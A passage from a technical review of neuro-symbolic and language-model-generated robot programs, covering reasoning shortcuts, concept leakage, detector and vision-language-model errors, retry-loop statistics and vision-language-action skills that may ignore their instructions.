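A language model arranges the same functions differently for each new task, so each function in a hybrid policy must still do its own job in a new arrangement. The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules are better at this. Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their visual networks on programs that were longer than those in training or that combined modules in new ways. Of the three, the least faithful tended to do best.

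The result for text was the opposite. The researchers trained a system on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Training directly on module outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, reviews a related test called CLOSURE, which recombines familiar kinds of questions about simple 3D scenes. One module network failed on the new combinations even when given the correct programs, so its modules may not have worked as intended once rearranged. A redesigned network, also given the correct programs, was nearly perfect on all but one family of questions. The two designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change helped.

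### Reasoning shortcuts

Engineers can sometimes work out before training whether a program leaves room for unfaithful modules. In a *reasoning shortcut*, a program gives correct final answers although its learned concepts do not have the intended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A network reports whether a camera image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian, and a fixed rule stops the car if either is present. If engineers train the network only on whether the car should stop, it may learn to report a red light whenever the image contains a pedestrian. The car still stops at the right times. But if the engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on with people in the road.

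The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The program has to determine whether they differ, an operation called exclusive or (XOR):

```
a = read_bit(image_1)
b = read_bit(image_2)
answer = (a != b)
```

Suppose that `read_bit` is a neural network and that training has left it with 0 and 1 swapped.

| True bits | What `read_bit` returns | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
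| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same | same |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | different | different |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different | different |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same | same |

The code and all the answers are correct, but `read_bit` always returns the wrong value. More training data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every possible case and the swapped network makes no errors that training could correct.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general condition. Let $g$ be the true values of the concepts, here the two bits, and let $\beta$ be the rule that turns concept values into an answer. Let $\alpha$ be the map from the true values to the values that the network returns. If the network is flexible enough to learn $\alpha$, then $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut when

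$$\alpha(g) \neq g \ \text{ for some } g, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

In other words, the network gets some concepts wrong in a way that the rule can't detect.

With this condition, we can count the shortcuts. A network that sees both images at once could map each of the four pairs of bits to any of the four pairs, which gives $4^4 = 256$ possible maps. The answer stays correct if each pair maps to one of the two pairs with the same answer, so $2^4 = 16$ maps fit the training data perfectly, of which one is the intended map and 15 are shortcuts. If the same classifier reads each image separately, as in the code above, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the program adds the bits instead of comparing them, that shortcut fails too, because two zeros would be read as ones and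 add up to 2.

With three bits and a network that sees them all together, the same calculation gives $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ maps with perfect answers. Marconato and colleagues tested this case with three types of system that combine a neural network with logical rules. They trained 30 models of each type on every combination of bits. All 90 gave nearly perfect answers but had learned a shortcut, even though the networks received the true bits as input and could have copied them. When the researchers forced the models to process each bit separately, none learned a shortcut.

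### Finding and removing shortcuts

A shortcut is possible only when the rule is ambiguous. The driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights the same way, so a network can learn to stop correctly while confusing the two. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and treats the search for them as a constraint satisfaction problem. The software countrss estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network.

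The overview by Marconato and colleagues discusses ten remedies and finds none that is best in every case. The swapped bits show how some of them differ:

| Remedy | How it applies to the two bits | Effect on the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Tell the network the true bits in some training images | Removes it |
| A second task | Train on the sum of the bits as well as on XOR | Removes it |
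| Separate processing | Have one classifier read each image alone | Leaves it, but removes the other 14 shortcuts |
| Reconstruction | Require a second network to redraw the images from the returned bits | Leaves it, because swapped bits carry the same information |

Researchers may be able to detect a shortcut even when they can't remove it. They can train several networks on the same task and compare the concepts the networks output. If one network labels an image 0 and another labels it 1, yet both get every final answer right, at least one has learned a shortcut. If the networks agree, they may still all have learned the same shortcut. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a network's output should express uncertainty between meanings that its training data can't distinguish. In practice, according to Marconato and colleagues, these systems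 tend to assign very high confidence even to wrong concepts.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive and may lower accuracy on the task. Marconato and colleagues measured the effect of adding labels on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Without concept labels, their system had an F1 score of 71.4 (out of 100) for the car's actions and 39.4 for the concepts. With labels, the concept score rose to 60.5, but the action score fell to 68.2. A network trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3 on the concepts, so part of the shortfall arises because the concepts are hard to see and some are poorly labeled.

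Shortcuts also weaken formal checks. An engineer could prove that a car stops whenever its `pedestrian` function returns true, but if the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the proof would not show that the car stops for pedestrians.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A related problem affects *concept bottleneck models*, which divide a neural classifier in two to make it readable. The first part scores named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red head or a long beak. The second part predicts the species from those scores, often with a simple weighted sum, and is usually also learned rather than written by hand.

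In these models, information can leak through the concept scores. A score such as 0.83 can hold more information than a yes or a no, and if both parts train together, small differences in the score can encode facts about the image that the concept's name doesn't cover. For instance, the red-head score might be slightly higher for birds photographed over water, and the second part could use this to recognize a seabird. The score might still always be correct when rounded to a yes or a no, whereas the swapped bits have the wrong values.

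Information also leaks through the words in Subramanian and colleagues' module networks. Berlot-Attwell explains that if the sentence mentions red, a function meant to find objects to the left of a cube may learn to find red objects to the left of it, which makes the function's name misleading.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends the theory of shortcuts to models that learn both the concepts and the rule, and can learn both incorrectly. These joint shortcuts were very common in its simulations. Contrastive learning was the only remedy that helped, and it helped only partly. It trains a network to give the same output for slightly altered copies of an image and different outputs for different images.

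Control code is less prone to leakage. Lines 6 and 9 of the moka-pot program use the detector's score only to discard regions and pick the best one, and no training process adjusts those lines to extract other information from the score.

### What changes with a pretrained detector

Most of the robot programs described so far call detectors that other people trained beforehand. The robot's successes and failures don't change the detector's weights, so the process that produced Subramanian and colleagues' score of 0.11 doesn't occur. The detectors also learned from images with labeled regions, which serve as concept labels, the most direct remedy for shortcuts. For a common object with an ordinary name, a reader therefore has better reason to trust `detect` than a `find` module that learned only from final answers.

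But the phrase in the code may still not match the category that the network learned. To see how this happens, it helps to know how a phrase becomes a list of regions. Besides scoring each region against the phrase, SAM 3, the network that Fu and colleagues' robot agents use, estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image at all. The score of region $i$ is

$$s_i = p \cdot q_i$$

where $p$, the *presence score*, is the estimated probability that the image contains the thing described, and $q_i$ is how well region $i$ matches if it does. The program keeps the regions with $s_i \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the cutoff. Since $q_i$ is at most 1, a presence score below the cutoff removes every region, however well it matches. With the moka-pot program's cutoff of 0.5 and a presence score of 0.3, the program returns "no pot found" even if the network has outlined the pot exactly.

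*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) measured how much this depends on wording. On a set of photographs of transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted the phrase "glass" as present in 93% of the images and "seethrough object" in 1%. Yet its map of the matching pixels was almost equally good for both phrases. The overlap with the correct area was 0.88 for "glass" and 0.84 for "seethrough object", where 1 is perfect. The network could locate the objects with either phrase, but the presence score would have suppressed the result for "seethrough object".

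SAM 3 accepted the phrase "camouflaged object" for only 2% of pictures of camouflaged animals. SAM 3.1, a later version, behaved almost identically across the 15 test sets. Phrases like "camouflaged object" describe a property instead of naming a kind of thing, and a language model could easily write one into a program if a person asked for "the see-through jar".

A detector can also detect an object but give it the wrong name. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) ran SAM 3 on driving scenes with about 135,000 labeled objects. The model found 93.5% of the buses and 90.6% of the cars. But it outlined one in five construction vehicles under another label, usually "truck", and traffic cones were most often confused with barriers. A robot program that searched for construction vehicles would miss the mislabeled ones, even though the network had detected them.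 The paper attributes this to how the prompts divide up the categories, and tries to fix it with more specific phrases. Engineers can make such a fix in the code, but only after running the detector to see which names it confuses.

### When the object isn't there

A program often has to detect that something is absent. The moka-pot program should stop if there is no pot, but it stops only if every region scores below 0.5. If the counter holds a kettle that scores 0.6 for "moka pot", line 9 selects the kettle and the arm moves above it. Raising the cutoff prevents some of these errors, but it also makes the program miss more real pots.

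*Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (Khan et al., 2024) describes a simple failure of this kind. A language model wrote a program to decide whether the animal in a picture was a squirrel or a dog. The program searched for a squirrel, answered "squirrel" if it found one and answered "dog" otherwise. According to its documentation, the search function returned an empty list when nothing matched. But the detector, Grounding DINO, returned the dog as a squirrel, so the program wrongly answered "squirrel".

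A reader could have found one weakness in that program without running it. The program answers "dog" whenever the detector finds no squirrel, even if the picture shows a cat. The error that actually occurred doesn't appear in the code. The documentation describes what the function should do, and the language model wrote the program as if the function would always do it.

Developers train against this problem. For *SAM 3* (2025), Meta's researchers collected phrases for which an earlier version of the network had drawn masks even though the phrases did not apply to the image. Training on more of these phrases improved the results, especially for deciding whether a phrase applied to the image. SAM 3 averaged 0.82 on this decision, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with scores from 0.70 to 0.90 in different kinds of images. Performance improved further when a separate AI verifier's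 judgment replaced SAM 3's presence score, which rates whether the phrase applies, so SAM 3 still makes errors on this decision that another network can correct.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) used SAM 3 to check another detector's labels. When the first detector labeled something a potted plant, SAM 3 searched the image for potted plants, and the system accepted the label only if SAM 3 found one in the same place. At one choice of cutoff, the system wrongly accepted 6.56% of objects that belonged to none of the known classes. It also rejected 5.00% of the detections it should have accepted, but nearly all of these rejections came from mistakes by the first detector. SAM 3 failed to confirm a real object in only 0.27% of cases. These are good results for common classes in ordinary photographs, but a function that wrongly accepts about one unfamiliar object in fifteen doesn't fully do what it is documented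 to do.

Error rates per object can also look better than error rates per image. *VIGIL* (2026) uses SAM 3 as the first step in checking AI-generated product pictures for mistakes. In a hand-labeled sample, every box that SAM 3 returned was correct in 52 images, and at least one was wrong in 45. This standard is strict, but a program that uses every returned box needs all of them to be right. If SAM 3 misses an object, later checks on that object fail, and if it returns one that isn't there, a later check reports a fault in the background.

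### Moving the condition out of the phrase

Phrases with a negation also cause errors. Khan and colleagues show Grounding DINO failing to find the right objects for "stools that aren't being used" and "the balloons without glasses". They chose these examples to show where generated programs do better, so we can't infer from them how often such failures occur.

The successful program for the stools searched for "stool", asked a vision-language model whether each stool was in use, and kept the ones where the answer was "no". This puts the negation in the code instead of the phrase, so a reader can see how the program handles it. The two remaining judgments, whether an object is a stool and whether it is in use, are simpler, but either can still be wrong.

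Some generated programs don't make this separation. For "steaks not on a utensil", the program searched for steaks and then passed the phrase "not on a utensil" to another network. This happened to work in the example, but the network handled the negation, so a reader can't check that step in the code. Two programs can therefore look equally clear even though one leaves more of the reasoning to the networks it calls.

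A practical check is to run the detector, with the program's exact phrase and cutoff, on photographs from the robot's own camera, some with the object and some without. The photographs without the object should include things that resemble it, such as kettles when the object is the moka pot. A few dozen labeled images can reveal that a phrase almost never works or that the detector regularly accepts the wrong object, though they won't establish a precise error rate.

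### Fine-tuning on task success

Testing a detector once is enough only if its weights stay the same. Suppose engineers fine-tune `detect` on the robot's own attempts, using only task success as feedback. Line 10 moves the arm above the region that the detector returns, so a region covering just the handle might lead to better grasps than one covering the whole pot. After enough training, `detect(image, "moka pot")` could return handles. The robot would succeed more often with the same code, but another program that used `detect` to check whether the pot fits under a shelf would measure only the handle.

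Marconato and colleagues describe a similar risk for the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. If engineers fine-tune it on a new task in which the car must also stop at stop signs, it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing. Both cases are hypothetical, but they follow from the condition for reasoning shortcuts, because an unintended meaning can get feedback as good as the intended one gets, or better. Engineers can reduce the risk by including labeled regions in the fine-tuning data and repeating the test on labeled images before any program uses the new weights.

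## Questions to a language model used as conditions in the code

A detector takes a short phrase, and engineers can test it against labeled regions. A model query accepts any question at all, and its answer often goes straight into an `if` statement, as on line 13 of the moka-pot program. Another program might check the pot before letting go of it:

```
if ask(image, "Is the pot stable?"):
    release()
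else:
    regrasp()
```

The condition reads like plain English, so it is easy to assume that one knows what it tests.

### From a question to a branch

When Python reaches this `if` statement, `ask` first assembles a prompt. It usually adds text that the control code doesn't show, such as "Answer yes or no", and it may shrink the image. The network then computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If "yes" and "no" are the only serious candidates, the probability of "yes" is

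$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/T}}$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the two scores and $T$, the *temperature*, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that "yes" scores 0.4 higher than "no" and $T$ is 1. The model then answers "yes" to the same question about the same image 60% of the time, and two calls in a row disagree 48% of the time. With the temperature at zero, the software always picks the higher score, which makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate.

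`ask` also has to turn the model's text into a value. If it returned the text itself, the robot in the code above would release the pot even after the answer "no", because Python treats any non-empty string as true. Programs differ in which answers they count as "yes". Line 13 accepts only the exact string "yes", while a generated test in *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) accepts any answer that contains "yes", which would include "I can't say yes for certain".

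The source code of `ask` shows the prompt template, the temperature and the conversion, but not how the network computed its two scores. Text visible in the scene, such as a label or a note, can also influence the answer.

### Where the definition of "stable" is

No line of the program defines "stable". The pot might be upright but still rocking, or its base might stick out 1 cm over the edge of the burner. The network's weights and the exact prompt determine whether these cases count, and a reader can find out only by showing the network such images. A programmer could write a geometric test instead:

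```
def is_stable(pot, burner):
    tilt = angle(pot.axis, VERTICAL)                    # degrees
    offset = distance(pot.base_center, burner.center)   # meters
    return tilt < 5 and offset < 0.03
```

A reader can see that a pot tilted by 6 degrees fails this test, that an upright pot 2 cm off center passes, and that the function does not check for rocking. Neural networks may still supply the pot's axis and position, so the reader has to trust those measurements, but they can examine and object to the rule that uses them to decide whether the pot passes.

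Generated programs sometimes define a concept with a simple rule. In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) asked for the car in the correct lane. When told that the picture was taken in the United States, the model wrote code that checks whether a car's center is to the right of the image's center. For the United Kingdom, the code checks whether it is to the left. Anyone who reads the code can see that this is a crude definition of a lane, which would fail if the road were off to one side of the photograph.

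### Model queries outside robotics

ViperGPT's programs can also call two query functions. `simple_query` sends part of an image and a question to a vision-language model, and `llm_query` sends text to GPT-3. To find a drink without alcohol in a photograph, a program detects the drinks, asks "What is this?" about each, and inserts the answer into a second question, "Does the … have alcohol?" It returns the first drink for which the answer is exactly "no". A reader can't tell from the code whether a beer with 0.5% alcohol qualifies. If the vision-language model misidentifies a bottle, GPT-3 may give a correct answer about a different drink.

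Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", since the program computes its result directly from the intermediate answers. This fairly describes how the program uses the answers, but it doesn't establish module-wise faithfulness, which depends on whether the drinks that GPT-3 labels "no" are free of alcohol.

*Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2022) describes Binder, a system that puts questions to a language model inside database queries. In one example, a user asks for the best-selling shirt made in North America, but the table lists only countries. The language model writes an ordinary query in SQL, a standard database language, except for one term, `f("North America?"; Made_in)`. Binder sends the column of countries to the model, which outputs yes or no for each, and the SQL code filters the table by those answers.

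Cheng and colleagues tested this on questions about tables, separating the questions with a known SQL solution from the rest. Codex both wrote the programs and answered the queries in them.

| Method | SQL solution known | No SQL solution known | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex answers directly | 53.4% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| Codex writes plain SQL | 68.4% | 31.2% | 60.2% |
| Binder | 71.8% | 41.3% | 65.0% |

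Binder was much better than direct answers on questions that could be answered mostly in SQL, but only 1 percentage point better on the others. This suggests that using a program does little to improve answers that depend on the model's judgment.

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets a model call functions that are never defined. The software tries to run each line in Python. If Python raises an error, the software gives a language model the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and the model writes what the values should be after that line. One example asks how many fruits a person has, given an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program loops over the items and calls `is_fruit` on each, and the model has to simulate those calls.

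The program's answer is 7, so the model didn't count the pepper. Most people would agree, but a botanist would answer 8, and the code is consistent with both answers. Chain of Code reached 84% on a collection of 23 difficult language tasks, 12 points higher than step-by-step reasoning in English. But it gives the model any line that raises a Python error, even if the cause is a misspelled variable. A reader has to work out which lines Python can run to know which ones have an exact meaning.

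Some programs query a model in bulk. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text as a Python variable and have a model write code that cuts it into pieces, queries a model about each piece and combines the answers. A single line inside a loop can produce thousands of separate model judgments.

Zhang and colleagues also switched these queries off, leaving the programs only rules that could be expressed in code. One of their benchmarks, OOLONG, requires sorting almost every entry in a long list by meaning and then combining the results. GPT-5's programs scored 36 without queries and 56 with them, while GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the whole list itself. Without queries, programs written by another model, Qwen3-Coder, used keyword rules, which anyone can check but which often capture a sentence's meaning poorly. On questions about large collections of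 source code, however, Qwen3-Coder scored higher without queries (66) than with them (56).

### When the program is a single question

Taken to the extreme, a generated program could have one line:

```
return image.simple_query(question)
```

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the query contains the user's whole question and all the data, the program is equivalent to having the model solve the problem end to end. Like the one-line loop around a vision-language-action model (VLA), such a program is easy to read but reveals nothing about how the system reaches its answer.

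Searches found no published count of how often models write such programs. The nearest figures come from Koo and colleagues, who studied program failures. When a program raises an error in their version of ViperGPT, the software discards the program and sends the whole question to BLIP-2, a vision-language model. With programs written by a small model, Llama3-8B, this happened on 3.3% of the questions in GQA, a large set of questions about photographs.

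In PropTest, the share was 10.0%. PropTest also generates tests for each answer, and a failed test triggers the same fallback. For a question about the cuisine in a photograph, the tests check that the answer is a short piece of text and ask a language model whether it names a type of cuisine. The language model's reply can therefore determine whether the program's result is used. Allowing tests of this kind raised the number of failed tests on GQA from 469 to 1,001 and accuracy from 45.6% to 46.1%.

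In all these cases, the code a reader would study did not produce the answer. The counts also leave out programs that ran without errors but contained only one question, so the share of answers that came from a single query could be higher. Writing a program also doesn't always improve accuracy. BLIP-2 alone answered 42.4% of the GQA questions correctly, compared with about 40% for ViperGPT's programs when Llama3-8B wrote them.

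### How often the answers are right

A robot program usually queries a model to check whether something worked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how well vision-language models do this. It collected 2,197 recorded attempts at manipulation tasks from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots, and gave 13 models the instruction and recording for each attempt. It reports *balanced accuracy*, which averages the rates at which a model recognizes successes and failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

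Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 0.77 across the sources, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. The test left out the most capable commercial models of 2026, which may do better. Five networks that researchers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, labels almost everything a failure. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, on a test where about 80% of the attempts were failures.

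The models judged outcomes well when they only needed to see which object had moved, and badly when the outcome depended on contact. On a set of precise assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. The question on line 13, whether the gripper is holding the pot, is about contact. In one recording, a gripper never closed on some grapes. The grapes appear to be between its jaws from one camera, but two others show them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

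Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it tended to resolve doubts in favor of success, though they caution that they followed no fixed protocol. The reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. Cropping the images to the relevant region raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 answers but making 160 others wrong.

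Two models with similar scores can also disagree about which attempts succeeded. Gemini and Gemma both misjudged only 27% of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged. An engineer who replaced one with the other inside `ask_vlm` would change which grasps count as successful, although the control code and the overall accuracy would stay almost the same. The model can also change without any decision by the engineer, because companies update and withdraw the models they host. Koo and colleagues used public models in their main experiments for this reason.

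The same model can also give different answers between runs. Of 30 FailBench recordings that all show failures, Gemini recognized 12 as failures in the main results and 17 in a later comparison that used the same uncropped recordings. The sampling settings may have differed, so this is a warning sign and not a controlled measurement. Engineers can test queries by repeating them, rewording them and asking the opposite question. If a model answers "yes" both to "Is the gripper holding the pot?" and to "Is the gripper empty?", at least one answer is wrong, and the code can reject the check. Even if the two answers are consistent, both can be wrong.

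### Writing the check once

A language model can also write a test instead of answering a question. In *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o divides a task into subgoals, such as carrying a pan to the stove, and lists conditions for each in words, for instance that the pan must stay level. A segmentation network marks the relevant parts of the camera images, and the software reduces each part to a few points in space. GPT-4o then looks at the images with these points numbered and writes a Python function that uses their positions to check a condition. For the pan, the function reports a failure if the surface tilts by more than 15 degrees.

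While the robot moves, a tracking network updates the points and Python keeps running the function. The software doesn't call GPT-4o again until the robot completes the subgoal or a check fails. Zhou and colleagues compared this with DoReMi, a system that keeps asking a vision-language model about the current image. They used 60 simulated trials for each condition:

| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
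|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, with the gripper often dropping blocks | 21.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Stacking, with placement errors of up to 3 cm | 15.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Sweeping half the blocks (give or take 10%) into an area | 0% | 16.7% | 75.0% |

The gap in the first row is only 7 trials, but the others are larger. Repeated questions lowered the success rate in a separate tea-pouring task. The robot's controller succeeded in 1 or 2 of every 10 trials by itself and in none with DoReMi, because the model misjudged the teapot's tilt from single images. With Code-as-Monitor, it succeeded in 3 to 5 of every 10.

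Much of Code-as-Monitor's advantage over DoReMi may come from better measurements rather than from writing the check as code. Code-as-Monitor used depth measurements and a segmentation network that Zhou and colleagues had trained for the purpose, while DoReMi relied on single images. When Zhou and colleagues took the points from a general-purpose network instead, average success at putting a book on a shelf fell from 65% to 42.5%.

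GPT-4o still decides what to check and where to set the limit, but its decision becomes a line of code containing the number 15, which stays the same until the subgoal ends. A reader can see the limit in that line but can't tell from it whether the tracked points are really on the pan.

Sometimes a sensor can replace the question. *Discovering Object Attributes by Prompting Large Language Models with Perception-Action APIs* (Mavrogiannis, Yuan and Aloimonos, 2025) gives a language model both query functions and robot actions. To compare the weights of objects in a simulated house, the generated program goes to an object, picks it up and calls `measure_weight`. On line 13, a program could similarly check how far apart the fingers are, since fingers that have closed completely have no handle between them. Other conditions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, have no such measurement and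 no workable definition in code.

### Retrying until the answer is yes

The moka-pot program repeats the grasp until the model answers "yes", so its result depends on how often that answer is wrong. Suppose that the model is right about 77% of successful attempts and 77% of failed ones. This matches the best average in FailBench, but the equal rates are an assumption. In general, let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $a$ the share of successes that the model passes and $b$ the share of failures that it rejects. Then

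$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)(1-b)}$$

If 60% of 1,000 attempts succeed, the model passes 462 of the 600 successes and 92 of the 400 failures, so 83% of the attempts it passes are successes. If only 30% succeed, it passes 231 of the 300 successes and 161 of the 700 failures, and that share falls to 59%.

Suppose the program resets the scene after each rejection and tries again until an attempt passes. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the final result is right 59% of the time, however many attempts came before it. This is better than making a single attempt, but the program always ends by reporting success, and 41% of those reports are false.

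The calculation assumes that each reset restores the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that the model's errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. Real errors may also depend on the scene. If the camera is placed where every empty gripper appears full, the model accepts every failed attempt as a success, and only 25% of the final results are successes.

The moka-pot program stops after three attempts. Under the same assumptions, and if a held pot always reaches the burner, it correctly returns "done" in 46% of runs, wrongly returns "done" in 32% and gives up in the remaining 22%.

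The kind of error matters too. All three models in this table have a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and 30% of attempts succeed:

| Successes passed | Failures rejected | Average number of attempts | Final results that are successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 77% | 77% | 2.6 | 59% |
| 64% | 90% | 3.8 | 73% |

The top row corresponds to the bias toward success that Navasardyan and colleagues describe, so 59% is probably too high for a model with that bias. The figure could be even lower for a judgment about fine contact. The best balanced accuracy that any model reached on the assembly tasks was 60%. If both rates were 60%, the same loop would end in a real success only 39% of the time.

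## Learned motor skills called as functions

The retry calculation treated each grasp as an event with a fixed chance of success. The grasp itself happens inside a learned skill, which a program might call like this:

```
run_skill("pick up the pot by its handle", done=pot_is_held, max_chunks=80)
```

The function behind that line is also short, and it looks much the same for every skill:

```
def run_skill(instruction, done, max_chunks):
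    for _ in range(max_chunks):
        images, joints = observe()
        actions = vla(images, joints, instruction)
        for a in actions[:5]:
            send_to_controller(a)
        if done(observe()):
            return "condition met"
    return "out of time"
```

The VLA's output is an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first five, then the network receives new images and computes another chunk. *SkillWeaver* (2026) describes policies that run at about this pace in LIBERO, with 20 commands a second and a new chunk every 5 steps. The program limits the call above to 80 chunks, which at that rate is at most 400 commands over 20 seconds, but it doesn't contain the commands themselves.

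Something outside the VLA usually has to end the call. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, note that VLAs lack a reliable stop signal. They give each skill a step limit, and every 200 steps (about 7 seconds) a vision-language model judges whether the skill has finished. In *Harness VLA* (2026), a language model supplies the instruction and a stopping condition, and the VLA runs until the condition holds or it reaches its chunk limit.

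A program that calls a skill needs information about why the skill stopped. If it treats every return as a success, it will handle a timeout as if it were a finished grasp. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which applies VLAs to video games, uses a learned detector to end each call and a separate check to label the result a success, a failure or "interrupted". "Interrupted" means the call ended before the check could establish either success or failure.

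### Whether the instruction determines the movement

The words "by its handle" may not affect the grasp, even though they look like a setting that fixes it in the way that three coordinates fix the destination of `place_at`. A VLA receives the instruction alongside its camera images, but its output need not depend on both. If every training scene goes with a single task, the network can do well in training by using the images alone. As with a reasoning shortcut, good results don't establish that the instruction has its intended effect.

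Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from small changes in where the objects start. They replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made almost the same movements. When they took the salad dressing away, the robot still reached to where the dressing usually stood and grasped at nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

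In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, a blank instruction. Its success rate stayed largely unchanged on LIBERO's object suite, where the tasks differ in which object the robot picks up, and fell significantly only on the suite of long tasks. In another test, they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. The success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

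The second test, with the tomato sauce, is stronger evidence than the nonsense strings because there was a correct movement and the robot didn't make it. No movement is correct for "xxx", so repeating the usual one doesn't show that the network would also ignore a meaningful alternative.

LIBERO-PRO also has a larger test in which the task changes. Its published scores were consistent with the same conclusion, but Wang and colleagues, who built RoboDuo, found a flaw in the evaluation. The robot's instruction came from the task's file name, which described the original task, while the simulator scored the robot on the changed one. A robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have scored close to zero. In the published results, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, an earlier relative of $\pi_{0.5}$, never succeeded, and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

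Wang and colleagues repeated the test with instructions that matched the scored goal, using their own copy of $\pi_{0.5}$:

| LIBERO suite | Original tasks | Changed tasks, original instruction (published) | Changed tasks, matching instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.4% | 1.0% | 60.6% |
| Object | 98.0% | 1.0% | 25.2% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Long | 93.6% | 1.0% | 11.2% |

The published column comes from a different copy of $\pi_{0.5}$, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference between the last two columns. Still, the corrected results weaken the claim that this VLA ignores language. A large gap remains between the original and changed tasks, which could come from poor use of the instruction, movements that training didn't cover, or both. X-VLA, another network that Wang and colleagues tested, succeeded in 0 to 18% of trials with the matching instructions,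 compared with 87 to 100% on the original tasks.

How much an instruction matters therefore depends on the VLA and the task, and the code doesn't show it. Engineers can test a skill by starting it several times from the same scene, with "by the handle" in some runs and "by the lid" in others. If the fingers go to the same place either way, the phrase has no effect in that scene. The control code can also check some things that the VLA doesn't. In the moka-pot program, line 7 stops the robot if the detector finds no pot, so the skill doesn't start reaching for a pot that isn't there.

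### From one skill to the next

Rui and colleagues tested whether skills that work well on their own also work, apart from some bad luck, when a program calls them in sequence. They used skills based on $\pi_{0.5}$ in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household activities.

The researchers first ran each skill alone, starting from a moment in a human demonstration when that skill was about to begin. Grasping succeeded in 28 of 29 trials, putting an object into a container in 11 of 13, and moving to a target in 27 of 35. Placing an object on a surface and opening a door never failed, but these had only 6 and 7 trials. They then had an agent call the same skills in sequence to carry out ten household tasks, three times each. On average, the robot completed 19.5% of the steps in a reference plan. It completed half the plan for turning on a radio and none of the one for hiding Easter eggs.

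Some decline is expected when skills are chained, because one failure can block every later step. If a 12-step plan alternated between moving and grasping, had the success rates from the isolated trials, and ended at the first failure, the robot would complete 41% of the steps on average. The three tasks with 12-step plans averaged only 10%, even though the agent could retry and change its plan. The comparison is rough because the real plans also used other skills and the scoring differed. A vision-language model judged the isolated trials, and people reviewed its decisions. One person scored the chained runs from video and gave no credit for valid alternatives to the reference plan.

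Rui and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the state in which each skill starts. In a chain, the previous skill may leave the gripper at an odd angle, push an object aside or turn the camera away from the next target. The demonstrations contain few such states, so the network gets little training on them.

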